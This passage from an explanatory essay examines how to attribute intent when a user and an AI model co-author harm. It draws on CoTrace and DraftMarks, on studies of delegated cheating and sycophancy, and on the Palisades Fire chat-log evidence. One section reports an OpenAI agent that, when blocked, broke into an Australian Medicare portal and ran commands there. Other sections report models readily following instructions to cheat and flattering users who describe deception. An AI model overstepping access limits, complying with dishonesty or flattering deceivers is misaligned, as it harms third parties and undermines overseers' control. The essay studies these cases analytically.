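To see how much errors affect the findings, Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 30% of the labels and repeated the analysis 300 times at each error rate. The models' overall share of the shaping moved by less than one percentage point, and each main finding held in at least 86% of trials. This is good evidence that the averages are reliable, because random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of conversations. They may not cancel out in a single conversation, where changing one label can cut the user's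 share from 75% to 36%.

The results also depend on which model acts as the judge. When Kim and colleagues gave other models the same list of actions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's requirements overlapped with GPT-5.2's by 70% on average, while those of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, overlapped by 28%. Llama traced 77% of requirements to the assistant, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. The judges agreed more when they all started from GPT-5.2's requirements and only had to label influence. Claude's scores for the users' shaping then correlated with GPT-5.2's at 0.84. But two judges can agree because they share a bias, and in a dispute about ChatGPT, a lawyer would point out that an OpenAI model had done the scoring.

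All of this testing used ordinary tasks, such as writing code or planning a trip. Kim and colleagues did not test CoTrace on people who were hiding a harmful purpose, but one of their simulations suggests that such people could distort the scores. When they told the model playing the user to be vague and tentative about what it wanted, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. Telling the simulated user to steer with open questions and invitations raised the share to 51%. Both strategies raised it in both the chat and agent settings.

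These simulated users were uncertain, not deceptive. But someone who wants a model to propose a fraud has good reason to be vague and ask leading questions, as the user did in the first history of the flat. The better they hid the plan, the more of it CoTrace would attribute to the model. An investigator who took a high score for the model as a sign of the user's innocence would therefore be more likely to clear a careful fraudster than a careless one.

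### Tools that track edits and code

Other tools record what happened to the text instead of where the ideas came from. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing tool that records whether a person or an AI wrote each stretch of text. For AI text, it also keeps the prompt and the full original output. The tool displays this history on the finished document. Masking tape marks passages that an AI first generated, and glue residue shows where the writer later removed AI text (Georgia Tech, *This New Tool Makes AI’s Role in Student Writing Visible*).

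The user changed nothing in the message about the flat, so it would be one unbroken strip of tape, which adds little to the transcript. If the user had changed "the flat is yours" to "the flat is almost certainly yours", it would be hard for them to claim that they had never read the sentence. An edit can be evidence of understanding in a way that a contribution score is not. The absence of edits proves much less, since people often leave text alone whether they are happy with it or haven't read it.

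Siddiqui and colleagues tested DraftMarks on 70 people, who read an essay someone had written with ChatGPT. Half used the tool, and the other half saw the essay with the AI's sentences highlighted and the chat log next to it. DraftMarks users correctly answered an average of 4.29 out of 7 questions about the essay and how it was written, compared with 2.86 for the others. Yet the readers with the chat log were nearly as confident in their assessment of the essay, averaging 5.27 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.81 for DraftMarks users. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the highlighting and the log gave these readers an illusion of understanding. Investigators often work from a finished document and a chat log, so they could easily have the same illusion.

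Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that traces may not fully convey what an author intended. They have added a feature that lets writers attach reasons to their choices, but have not yet tested whether it works. The feature might help a teacher understand a student's essay. But in a fraud case, a note saying that the user thought the schedule listed viewings would be about as convincing as the same statement to the police, especially since writers can add notes after they finish the draft.

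For code, Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard from the company behind an AI code editor. It labels ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can include the model's name and a link to the conversation that produced the code. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) explains that existing tools such as git blame can show that a line has changed, but not whether a person, an AI or both changed it. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the standard's supporters, though by April Thoughtworks reported only early interest from teams.

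If a user and a model had written a program to steal passwords, the labels would have the same problem as AI-text detection. "Mixed" covers both a person's changes to AI code and an AI's changes to a person's code, and an investigator often needs to know which happened. The link to the conversation would be more useful, but it is optional, and Cursor lets each company decide how to store the traces. Cursor also says the standard does not track legal ownership.

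### Does anyone own the plan?

Ye accepts that these methods can show where a judgment came from, but argues that they cannot show whether anyone owns it. To own a judgment, in Ye's sense, a person must understand it, endorse it and take responsibility for its consequences. If a model writes a criticism of a scientific paper, one reviewer might check it, agree with it and be able to defend it, while another might submit it without being able to explain it. A contribution trace would attribute the criticism to the model in both cases, but only the first reviewer owns it. Similarly, CoTrace can attribute the lie about the flat to the model without showing whether the user made it their own by typing "use it".

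*Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that the missing information never existed. People often form ideas while talking to a model, so there may be no point at which an idea was clearly theirs or the model's. Asking them afterwards may not help either. Zindulka and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that people often misremember where content came from, especially when they did some steps themselves and an AI did others. The user who drifted into the fraud might honestly not know whether they were already thinking of keeping the deposits when they asked about several applicants.

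Imteyaz and colleagues planned a workshop exercise in which people would use drafts and logs to work out who had the central idea of a report. They predicted that the logs would not give a definite answer, but they were going to write the logs themselves, so the prediction is more an argument than a finding. Some real logs will easily settle who had the idea, for instance if the user's first message sets out the entire fraud.

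Kim and colleagues provide a little evidence for Ye's view that people can agree about a trace and still disagree about what follows from it. They asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and assess two students' use of AI on an assignment, first from the raw logs and then with CoTrace. The assessors described broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave the first student 0 and the other gave the same student 100. Neither changed their mark after using CoTrace, though they revised three of their four estimates of how much the students had relied on AI.

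Kim and colleagues describe their scores as estimates, not measures of responsibility, and want people to make the final judgment. A trace is still useful in a dispute about facts. If the user told the police that the model had come up with taking several deposits, the transcript would show that the user raised the subject first. It would also show that the model wrote the lie, if a prosecutor claimed the user had. The two teaching assistants also found CoTrace faster than reading the raw logs, and one said that readers of a long log might be tempted to concentrate on the beginning.

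A criminal court also needs less than ownership in Ye's sense, because a person can commit fraud without being willing to take responsibility for the plan or able to defend it. In the flat case, a follow-up question or an edit could help prove that the user knew the message was or might be untrue, even if CoTrace gave the model most of the credit for the idea. Whether an aim that the model suggested can become the user's own is a separate question.

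CoTrace's scores are most reliable as averages, so they may be more useful for studying a model than for judging one user. A developer could run it on thousands of conversations about letting a flat and see how often the model proposes taking several deposits before the user does. If that happened regularly with users who had only asked for help finding a tenant, the developer would have a problem to fix, whatever the user in this case had intended.

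## Whose intention is it when the model supplies the harmful part?

The model wrote the message telling five applicants that the flat was theirs. The user may have asked for that message, left room for it, accepted it once the model had produced it, or never known about it. These cases are different evidence about the user, and small changes to the flat conversation produce each of them:

| What happened | In the flat example | What it shows about the user |
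|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the harm | "Help me take deposits from five people for one flat" | Strong evidence of purpose, whoever chose the wording |
| The user sets a vague goal and leaves the means open | "Make as much as you can from this flat" | They want money, but may or may not expect fraud |
| The model suggests the harm and the user adopts it | The model proposes five deposits, and the user reads the schedule and types "use it" | They intend the fraud from then on, if they understood it |
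| The model acts harmfully without the user's knowledge | The user asks an agent to find a tenant, and it takes five deposits overnight | No intent to defraud, though perhaps carelessness |

The original conversation mixes the second and third cases. The user opened with a vague goal, raised the idea of several applicants and then approved the model's version of that idea. One plan can also contain several harmful parts that belong to different cases, so an investigator has to classify each part separately.

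### The user asks for the harm

Intent is easiest to attribute when the user directly requests the harmful plan, even if the model does nearly all the writing. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. It separates the content a system contributes from its influence on what the user wants. If a program turns a rough sketch into a finished drawing, and the user corrects it until it matches the picture in their head, the program has supplied most of the content but none of the intent. Likewise, the intent is the user's when they ask for a five-deposit fraud and let the model choose the words.

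A request isn't conclusive evidence of intent, because people also ask for harmful text for a novel, for a safety test or as a joke. It is strong evidence only for the harm it describes. If the user asks for five deposits and the model adds a forged tenancy agreement, the request is good evidence that the user intended the fraud, but much weaker evidence that they intended the forgery.

### The user leaves the means open

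People often give vague instructions for innocent reasons. Someone who asks a letting agent to find a tenant doesn't list the laws to obey, and a capable assistant is valuable largely because nobody has to spell out the steps. But vagueness also helps someone who wants a dishonest result without asking for it. If the model refuses, they have said nothing embarrassing. If it goes ahead, they can tell the police, and perhaps themselves, that the cheating was the model's idea.

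*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take this opportunity. Participants watched ten die rolls in private, reported each result, and earned the reported number in cents. An honest participant would make 35 cents on average, while one who reported ten sixes would make 60.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Some of those with a machine specified what it should report for each number on the die. Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports: one honest, one that always reported six, and one in between. A third group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

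| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example reports for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set the dial | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were very similar.

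Köbis and colleagues assigned people to the methods at random, so the table can be used to make a rough estimate of how many people would cheat only with the dial. If everyone willing to write a dishonest rule would also turn the dial towards profit, then out of 100 people, 25 would cheat with either method, 60 only with the dial and 15 with neither. About 70% of those who cheated with the dial (60 out of 85) would therefore not have written the same instruction as a rule.

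Köbis and colleagues explain this by saying that people don't like to see themselves as dishonest, and the dial lets them get the money without telling the machine how. That is plausible, but the experiment recorded people's choices, not their thoughts. There was little room for an innocent misunderstanding, because the machine could only increase the payment by misreporting the rolls. People can make money honestly from an empty flat, so asking a model to raise money from one is much weaker evidence of dishonesty. How much a vague goal reveals about the user's intent depends largely on whether there was an honest way to achieve it, and whether the user thought there was.

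The dial is also a poor guide to ordinary chats, in which people type their instructions. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for human and machine agents. They reported that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate for explicit rules. The study found no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. The dial may be more relevant to a product that lets a landlord choose a target such as "maximise rental income".

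Typed instructions can still be evasive. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Independent human raters thought that 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, while the people who wrote them put the figure at 25%. The gap came from instructions that the raters read as asking for a little cheating. The writers may have been hiding what they meant, or the raters may have read too much into loose wording. An investigator who finds a suspicious hint in a transcript has to consider the same two explanations.

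The models also followed instructions to cheat more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 participants to act as human agents and gave them a financial incentive to follow their instructions. When told to cheat fully, many refused and reported honestly. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of these requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. Newer models have replaced all four, so current rates may be quite different. Warnings reduced the cheating. The most effective one explicitly banned misreporting die rolls, but someone would have to write such a ban for every task.

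A refusal is useful to an investigator because the person giving the instructions must then drop the idea or insist on it, and insisting is good evidence of intent. An obedient model doesn't refuse, so the investigator doesn't get this evidence.

Ram and colleagues sort vague requests into three kinds. The user may be happy with any choice, may have a definite but unstated answer in mind, or may find out what they want only when they see the options. In the flat example, the first user doesn't care where the money comes from, the second has already settled on fraud, and the third decides when the schedule appears. Only the second intends fraud at the start. The first may be reckless if they realise that the model could well propose something dishonest. Deliberately avoiding the truth, which lawyers call wilful blindness, can even count as knowledge.

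These categories describe what a system assumes about its user, because Ram and colleagues could not recover anyone's state of mind from papers about software. They give an investigator only a list of possibilities, and what the user does next can help to choose between them. The flat user already had an honest proposal, to find one tenant and take one deposit, when they asked about several applicants. Passing it over suggests that they had something else in mind, or had just thought of it.

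### The model suggests the harm

A model can supply an aim without giving anyone an order. Ram and colleagues use the term "candidate steering" for systems that offer a set of options from which the user picks one. A different set of options would have left the user wanting something different. Other systems settle details that the user never mentioned, sometimes without the user noticing. Ram and colleagues warn that, over repeated exchanges, people may come to believe that the system's suggestion was their own idea, and they call the result an "induced intent".

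Their evidence for induced intent is thin. They cite one study, *VRCopilot* (2024), in which people laid out virtual rooms with help from an AI. It mainly compared how much agency and creativity people felt with different amounts of automation. Other experiments provide better support for parts of the idea:

- Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024), in *Corrupted Algorithms?*, gave people written advice before they reported a die roll for money. Advice that encouraged lying made them less honest, whether a person or a language model had written it. Telling them the source made no difference. Advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest.
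- Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.
- Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, found that a chatbot's advice changed people's answers to a moral dilemma, and that people underestimated how much it had influenced them.

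A model can therefore influence people's behaviour and opinions, and people are poor judges of that influence. None of these studies involved anything as serious as taking £4,000 from strangers, so they don't show how often a model's suggestion could lead someone to commit a crime they would otherwise have avoided. But a user who sincerely tells the police that the scheme was all their own idea may be mistaken.

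A model can also strengthen a plan that the user already has. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with its user or flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought these replies were better and were more willing to use the model again, which gives developers a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

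The experiments involved quarrels with friends rather than fraud, and they measured only what people said they would do. But a user with doubts about the five deposits could easily be reassured by a tidy schedule that included no objection to them. That reassurance would be a weak legal defence, because the English test for dishonesty does not depend on whether the user thought the scheme was fair. They would have a better defence if the model's output had misled them about the facts, for instance by wrongly stating that the other four applicants would get automatic refunds.

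### Does adoption make the aim fully the user's own?

A person adopts a suggestion by understanding it and accepting it as part of what they mean to do. There is a simple argument that the aim is then entirely their own. People get most of their plans from somewhere else, and nobody thinks a burglar is innocent because a friend suggested the house. Criminal liability generally depends on what someone intended when they acted, regardless of who first had the idea. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a related account in 1971, in which people act freely if they are moved by a desire they want to be moved by. A user who reads the schedule, wants the money and is content to get it this way seems to meet that condition.

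But whatever planted the idea may also have led the person to accept it. Alfred Mele (1995) imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has become devoted to her work through her own choices. Beth cares more about other things until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now endorses those values as sincerely as Ann does, but Mele argues that she is not autonomous in holding them. If he is right, even a thorough examination of someone's present state of mind can't show whether an aim is fully their own. The two flat users are a little like Ann and Beth, because they may want exactly the same thing by the time they type "use it".

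A chatbot's suggestion is very different from brainwashing, though, because the user could have closed the window or taken time to decide, whereas Beth had no chance to consider her new values and refuse them. In most cases, adopting the suggestion is enough for both intent and responsibility, provided that the user understood the plan, had a real chance to reject it and wasn't relying on something false that the model had told them. The argument is weaker when illness or months of flattery have impaired the user's judgement. That user may still intend the fraud but may deserve less blame for it.

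American law makes a similar distinction in the defence of entrapment. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent 26 months sending a man letters and questionnaires, many from invented organisations, before he ordered illegal pornography. He clearly meant to order it, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the government approached him. Entrapment would not help the flat user, because it covers pressure from the state, not from a commercial chatbot. But the case shows that even when a person intends a crime, the origin of that intention can affect whether it is fair to punish them.

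Ram and colleagues suggest that systems should record who introduced each part of an intent, which could help attribute responsibility to that party. The record would be useful, but like a CoTrace score, it could miss the decision to go ahead, which matters more to responsibility than who introduced an idea.

Following Bratman, Ram and colleagues distinguish a desire, which someone may weigh against others and set aside, from an intention, which settles what they will do. In almost all the papers they reviewed, the system acted on whatever the user communicated without distinguishing the two. If the flat agent had messaged the applicants as soon as the user asked whether several could pay, it would have acted on a plan the user had not adopted.

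### The model acts without the user's knowledge

In the fourth case, the user learns of the harm afterwards, if at all. This happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal. Anthony Albanese described the incident on 24 September in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to use the internet to research public spending on medicine. When it was repeatedly blocked, the agent looked for other ways to get the information.

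Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives more detail from documents tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

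The task doesn't suggest that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in. The portal offers free statistics to the public, so at least some of the research could have been done honestly. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". That is believable, but someone can be reckless about a result they did not intend. The important evidence would be what the researchers knew about how the agent behaved when blocked, and why they let it use the internet without the usual safeguards.

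OpenAI's response to the breach is easier to attribute than the agent's behaviour, because people decided when and how to report the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, and it sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public.

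OpenAI answered for the breach as a company. Albanese complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about the incident and the delay. The company apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate.

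Criminal responsibility was less clear. The government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said a taskforce would also consider whether current laws were fit for purpose. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to develop options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans to create an AI safety regulator. Some laws elsewhere already bar defendants from arguing that an AI acted alone.

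OpenAI had built the agent and given it the task, so it was the obvious company for the Australian government to hold to account. If a landlord's AI agent took five deposits overnight, the landlord and the agent's developer could each blame the other. The landlord could also adopt the scheme the next morning by keeping the money and leaving the applicants waiting.

### Who do observers blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that blame often falls on the wrong person when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can likewise absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. When a person and an AI model make a plan together, the nearest human is usually the user.

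Experiments on partly automated cars support her concern. In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid*, Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked people who was responsible when the automation failed and the driver had to take over immediately. Participants recognised that the automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash but still mainly blamed the driver. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described a car that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

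Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019), in *When Are Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, studied something closer to a joint plan. They based their stories on real incidents and varied whether a human decided alone, monitored an AI's decisions or received a recommendation from one. Participants faulted humans who monitored an AI less than those who decided alone or received a recommendation. In both joint arrangements, they faulted the human more than the AI.

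Not all the evidence fits Elish's account. In Carro and Lagnado's hacking story, participants blamed the AI more than the user when the user had asked only for money. This may be because the user never approved the hacking, whereas a driver is supposed to watch the road and a person who follows a recommendation has accepted it. All these participants read short stories and had no instructions from a judge, so a jury might decide differently. If approval does increase blame, jurors would probably be lenient with a landlord whose agent took five deposits overnight, and harsh with the user who typed "use it".

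That would be fair if the user had understood the schedule, but not if they had misread it. It would also let a company shift blame onto its users by adding an approval button, even if the button appeared so often that few people read what they were approving.

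## What can chat logs prove about a user's intent in court?

Jurors cannot observe a user's intent, so a prosecutor has to prove it from other facts. The user's chat history is an obvious place to look, though it is better evidence of what they asked than of why. A federal jury in Los Angeles had to weigh such evidence in June 2026, at the first trial of Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver whom prosecutors accused of starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire. They used his ChatGPT records mainly to argue that he had a motive, not that he had planned the fire with a chatbot, but the case still shows how a court can handle a user's prompts and how differently people can read them.

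### The ChatGPT records in the Palisades Fire case

Prosecutors alleged that Rinderknecht set fire to vegetation with a grill lighter near a hilltop clearing just after midnight on 1 January 2025. Firefighters thought they had put out this fire, known as the Lachman Fire. According to prosecutors, it smouldered in the roots until strong winds revived it on 7 January as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of homes. Rinderknecht pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, Steve Haney, argued that fireworks were the likely cause and that his client had only reported the fire.

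Nobody saw Rinderknecht light the fire. *Criminal Complaint* (2025), from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), relies largely on phone data. The data placed him in or just below the clearing when he first tried to call 911, 30 seconds after a camera first recorded the fire. He had told investigators that he was much further down the trail when he first saw it.

Agents also went through more than 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind*, reports that the lead agent, Michael Montevidoni, told jurors he had used the chatbot as a "diary". He complained to it about wealth inequality and climate change, and asked it, "Why am I so angry all the time?" Four other records show the range of the evidence:

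| When | What he asked ChatGPT | What investigators inferred |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | To paint a burning forest, a fleeing crowd and rich people laughing behind a gate | He was angry at the rich |
| 1 January 2025, about 12:17 a.m. | Whether you are at fault if your cigarettes start a fire | He was creating evidence of an innocent cause |
| About a week after agents interviewed him in January 2025 | How to make sure that he had deleted everything from an iCloud account | He was trying to destroy evidence |
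| Summer 2025 | For the address of DoorDash's chief executive, whom he said he was going to kill | He supported violence against the powerful |

The cigarette question came closest in time to the alleged crime. Rinderknecht typed it while he was on the phone to 911, and ChatGPT answered "Yes" and explained why. He was also recording his screen, and the three-minute video shows his attempts to call for help and the question. The ATF agent concluded that he wanted to prove he had tried to help and to create a record pointing to an accident.

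### What the judge let jurors do with the logs

Judge Anne Hwang gave the jury a limiting instruction, which tells jurors that they may use a piece of evidence for one purpose but not another. According to Luciano-Adams, Hwang said the ChatGPT records and internet searches were not evidence of the central arson claims. Jurors could consider them only as evidence of the defendant's possible motive, state of mind or intent. The logs were therefore relevant to the mens rea, but prosecutors had to use other evidence to prove the actus reus, that he set the fire.

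The instruction resembles a distinction in Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A prosecutor may not use someone's other acts to show that they have a bad character and so probably committed the crime, but may use them to show motive or intent. The distinction is difficult to apply in practice, because a juror who decides that Rinderknecht was angry enough to burn down a rich neighbourhood will find it hard to forget this when deciding whether he did so. Hwang later admonished the lawyers because some witnesses had speculated about Rinderknecht's general character.

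She also allowed Rinderknecht's prompts but barred prosecutors from showing jurors the images that ChatGPT made. *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect's vision of burning city*, a Bloomberg story republished by News Times, reports that she barred the images after Haney argued that they would be "very, very prejudicial". The story doesn't give her reasons. Federal judges can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, and that rule could plausibly apply here. Rinderknecht asked for a burning forest, but the model determined the colours, the faces and the size of the flames. A frightening picture could therefore turn jurors against him because of details he had never requested, while adding little to what his own words already showed.

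The ruling left some of the model's output in evidence. Jurors saw ChatGPT refuse one request because it depicted widespread suffering, and saw him reply, "That's the reality", which would make little sense without the refusal. In another exchange he swore at the chatbot for not following his description. Insisting after a refusal can be good evidence of intent, as noted earlier, but here he was insisting on a picture. This shows that he cared about the image, but it falls far short of showing that he meant to start a fire.

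The user's words would be much harder to separate from the model's in the case of the flat deposits. Rinderknecht's prompts describe what he wanted, but a jury couldn't understand "use it" without reading the five-deposit schedule and the message to the applicants. The model's output would also be evidence of what the user could have known. If the model had warned that only one applicant could move in, a prosecutor could use the warning to argue that the user knew this, without treating the model as a witness. The log would also record part of the crime, because the user set the false messages in motion by typing "use it". Rinderknecht's chats could only help to explain his alleged crime, which took place on a hillside.

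### The mistrial and the conviction

The first jury could not agree on any of the three charges, and Hwang declared a mistrial on 26 June. Ten of the twelve jurors had voted to acquit. Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn't Guilty* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes one of the ten, who gave her name as Syrena. She said there was "just not enough proof". She said the defendant was "just being human" when he used ChatGPT, and that she often talked to it herself. She was angry that prosecutors were "putting his character down". TechSpot (2026) reports that she told a local CBS station she did not believe the logs proved anything.

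She was only one juror, and the others may have had different reasons. Much of the defence concerned physical evidence. Residents had heard explosions and seen flashes, and investigators had left the site open for nearly two weeks. Still, her reaction suggests that private chats may not shock a jury as much as prosecutors expect. Many jurors now have embarrassing chats of their own. Laurie Levenson, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that jurors at a retrial would want "really solid evidence, not just inferences".

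Prosecutors obtained a new indictment with two charges, and limited the first to the Lachman Fire. *Deliberations Continue in Palisades Fire Arson Retrial* (2026) reports that prosecutor Matt O'Brien again argued, this time to a second jury, that anger, loneliness and a desire for revenge had driven Rinderknecht. O'Brien used witnesses, surveillance video, phone data and analysis of the scene to show that Rinderknecht had set the fire, and accused him of lying in an eight-hour interview. Johnson (2026), in *Palisades Fire arson retrial*, reports that the jury found Rinderknecht guilty on 20 November.

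There is no good evidence that the chat logs persuaded the jury at the second trial. The account of O'Brien's case does not mention ChatGPT, though he may still have used the logs, since he argued the same motive they had supported at the first trial. But Eastman (2026) reports in *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*, a legal blog post, that jurors pointed to Rinderknecht's own testimony as key evidence. The second trial also had different jurors and narrower charges, so even if prosecutors presented the same logs, the different result would not show that the logs had persuaded anyone.

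### Before, after and while covering up

In August 2026, The Washington Post counted at least 12 cases involving chat logs. People in such cases have asked chatbots about a crime beforehand, asked about the consequences afterwards or looked for help hiding what they had done.

Questions a user asked before the act can be the most damaging evidence in a chat log. In February 2026, police in Seoul were investigating a woman who had allegedly given drugged drinks to two men who died. They arrested her on a lesser charge, then changed it to murder after finding that she had asked ChatGPT what happens if someone takes sleeping pills with alcohol, and whether it could kill them. The questions mattered because a murder charge depends on what she knew or intended, and they were better evidence of that than a question about her anger would have been.

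Questions a user asks a chatbot after an act may come close to a confession. In Missouri in 2025, prosecutors charged a student with damaging cars in a university car park. Police said his phone contained a ChatGPT conversation from shortly after the damage, in which he seemed to describe smashing cars and asked whether anyone could identify him. This is stronger evidence of who did it than of any plan, because someone can act on impulse and panic afterwards.

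Rinderknecht's question about iCloud falls under attempts at concealment. Hayes (2026) reports in *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* that he asked it shortly after agents served a search warrant. Lawyers call this consciousness of guilt, but people whose phones have been seized may also want to hide an affair, drug use or private photographs. Investigators never gained access to the full account, so nobody could tell the jury what he was trying to delete.

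In all of these cases, the logs were evidence about a user, but Florida has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a gunman's use of ChatGPT before the Florida State University shooting.

### How much does a suspicious prompt prove?

A prompt is useful evidence to the extent that a guilty person is more likely than an innocent one to have typed it. Statisticians express this as:

odds of guilt after seeing the log = odds before × (chance of the log if guilty ÷ chance of the log if innocent)

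Suppose the other evidence leaves the odds of guilt at 1 to 1, or 50%. If a guilty person would be twice as likely as an innocent one to ask why they are so angry, the question raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the log instead contains details that a guilty person would be 100 times as likely to type, the odds become 100 to 1, or 99%. These numbers are invented, and no court asks jurors to do this calculation. But Syrena's remark that she talks to ChatGPT too implies that an innocent person would be about as likely as a guilty one to have written most of Rinderknecht's chats. Haney made the same point when he asked Montevidoni whether searching for Luigi Mangione, the man charged with killing an insurance executive, made someone an arsonist, and Montevidoni replied, "I don't see the connection".

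A longer log is also likely to contain more innocent messages that look sinister. If one in a thousand messages from an innocent person would look sinister after a nearby fire, a history of 8,000 messages would contain about eight of them. Investigators who search the whole history and show the jury only those eight can make an innocent person look dangerous. Ed Nordskog, a former fire investigator who testified for the defence, accused the agents of confirmation bias.

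Even a prompt that looks incriminating often has an innocent explanation:

- **Fiction or art.** The painting of a burning forest could be political satire. It shows the rich enjoying the disaster, and a person who finds that disgusting is not necessarily in favour of fires.
- **Curiosity.** Millions of people looked up Mangione or the Palisades Fire because both were in the news.
- **Venting.** People write things in a diary that they would never do, and a chatbot that replies at any hour may encourage them to write more.
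- **Fear of blame.** A person who had been smoking near a fire might well ask whether they were at fault.

The last of these fits the cigarette question well. Rinderknecht gave conflicting statements about whether he had smoked on the hillside that night. Investigators ruled out smoking as the cause because of the weather and how fast the fire grew, but that finding doesn't show what he was afraid of at 12:17 a.m. The screen recording doesn't settle the matter either, since an arsonist building an alibi would have a reason to make one, and so would an innocent man who thought the police might blame him. Hannah, Watt and Andone report in *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial* that the defence presented him as a concerned citizen, while prosecutors said that arsonists are known to call 911. The two readings also have different legal consequences. Someone who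 carelessly drops a cigarette may be negligent, but the federal charge required prosecutors to prove that he acted maliciously.

### Whose words are in the log?

A prosecutor must also show that the defendant typed the prompt, since families share tablets, colleagues share accounts, and an AI agent can send messages under its user's name. An American judge will generally admit a log if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine, and the jury then decides whether to believe it. The cigarette question easily meets that standard because Rinderknecht was using the same phone to call 911, but a message sent from a shared laptop at midday might not.

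A chat log may lack context that jurors need to judge intent. The chatbot may be responding to an earlier conversation or to saved instructions that the jury doesn't see. A request for "the most convincing version" could refer to a ransom note or to a scene in a novel, depending on the earlier messages. If prosecutors introduce part of a conversation, federal rules let the defence ask for other parts that jurors should, in fairness, consider at the same time. This doesn't help if the user has deleted those parts or the company no longer has them.

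Jurors can also mistake the model's wording for the user's, and the July 2024 painting may be an example. ATF quotes a polished prompt for a "dystopian painting divided into distinct parts that blend together seamlessly", with a "detailed and impactful" scene. Newsday quotes a prompt that O'Brien showed the first jury, apparently for the same picture, which sounds much more like speech: "So on the far left, we're going to have a burning forest". In 2024, ChatGPT commonly rewrote people's image requests as longer descriptions before sending them to its image generator. The polished version could be the model's expansion of the defendant's idea, or he could have written it himself. In another message he told ChatGPT to "stick to what you said initially", which suggests that the model had already described a scene in its own words.

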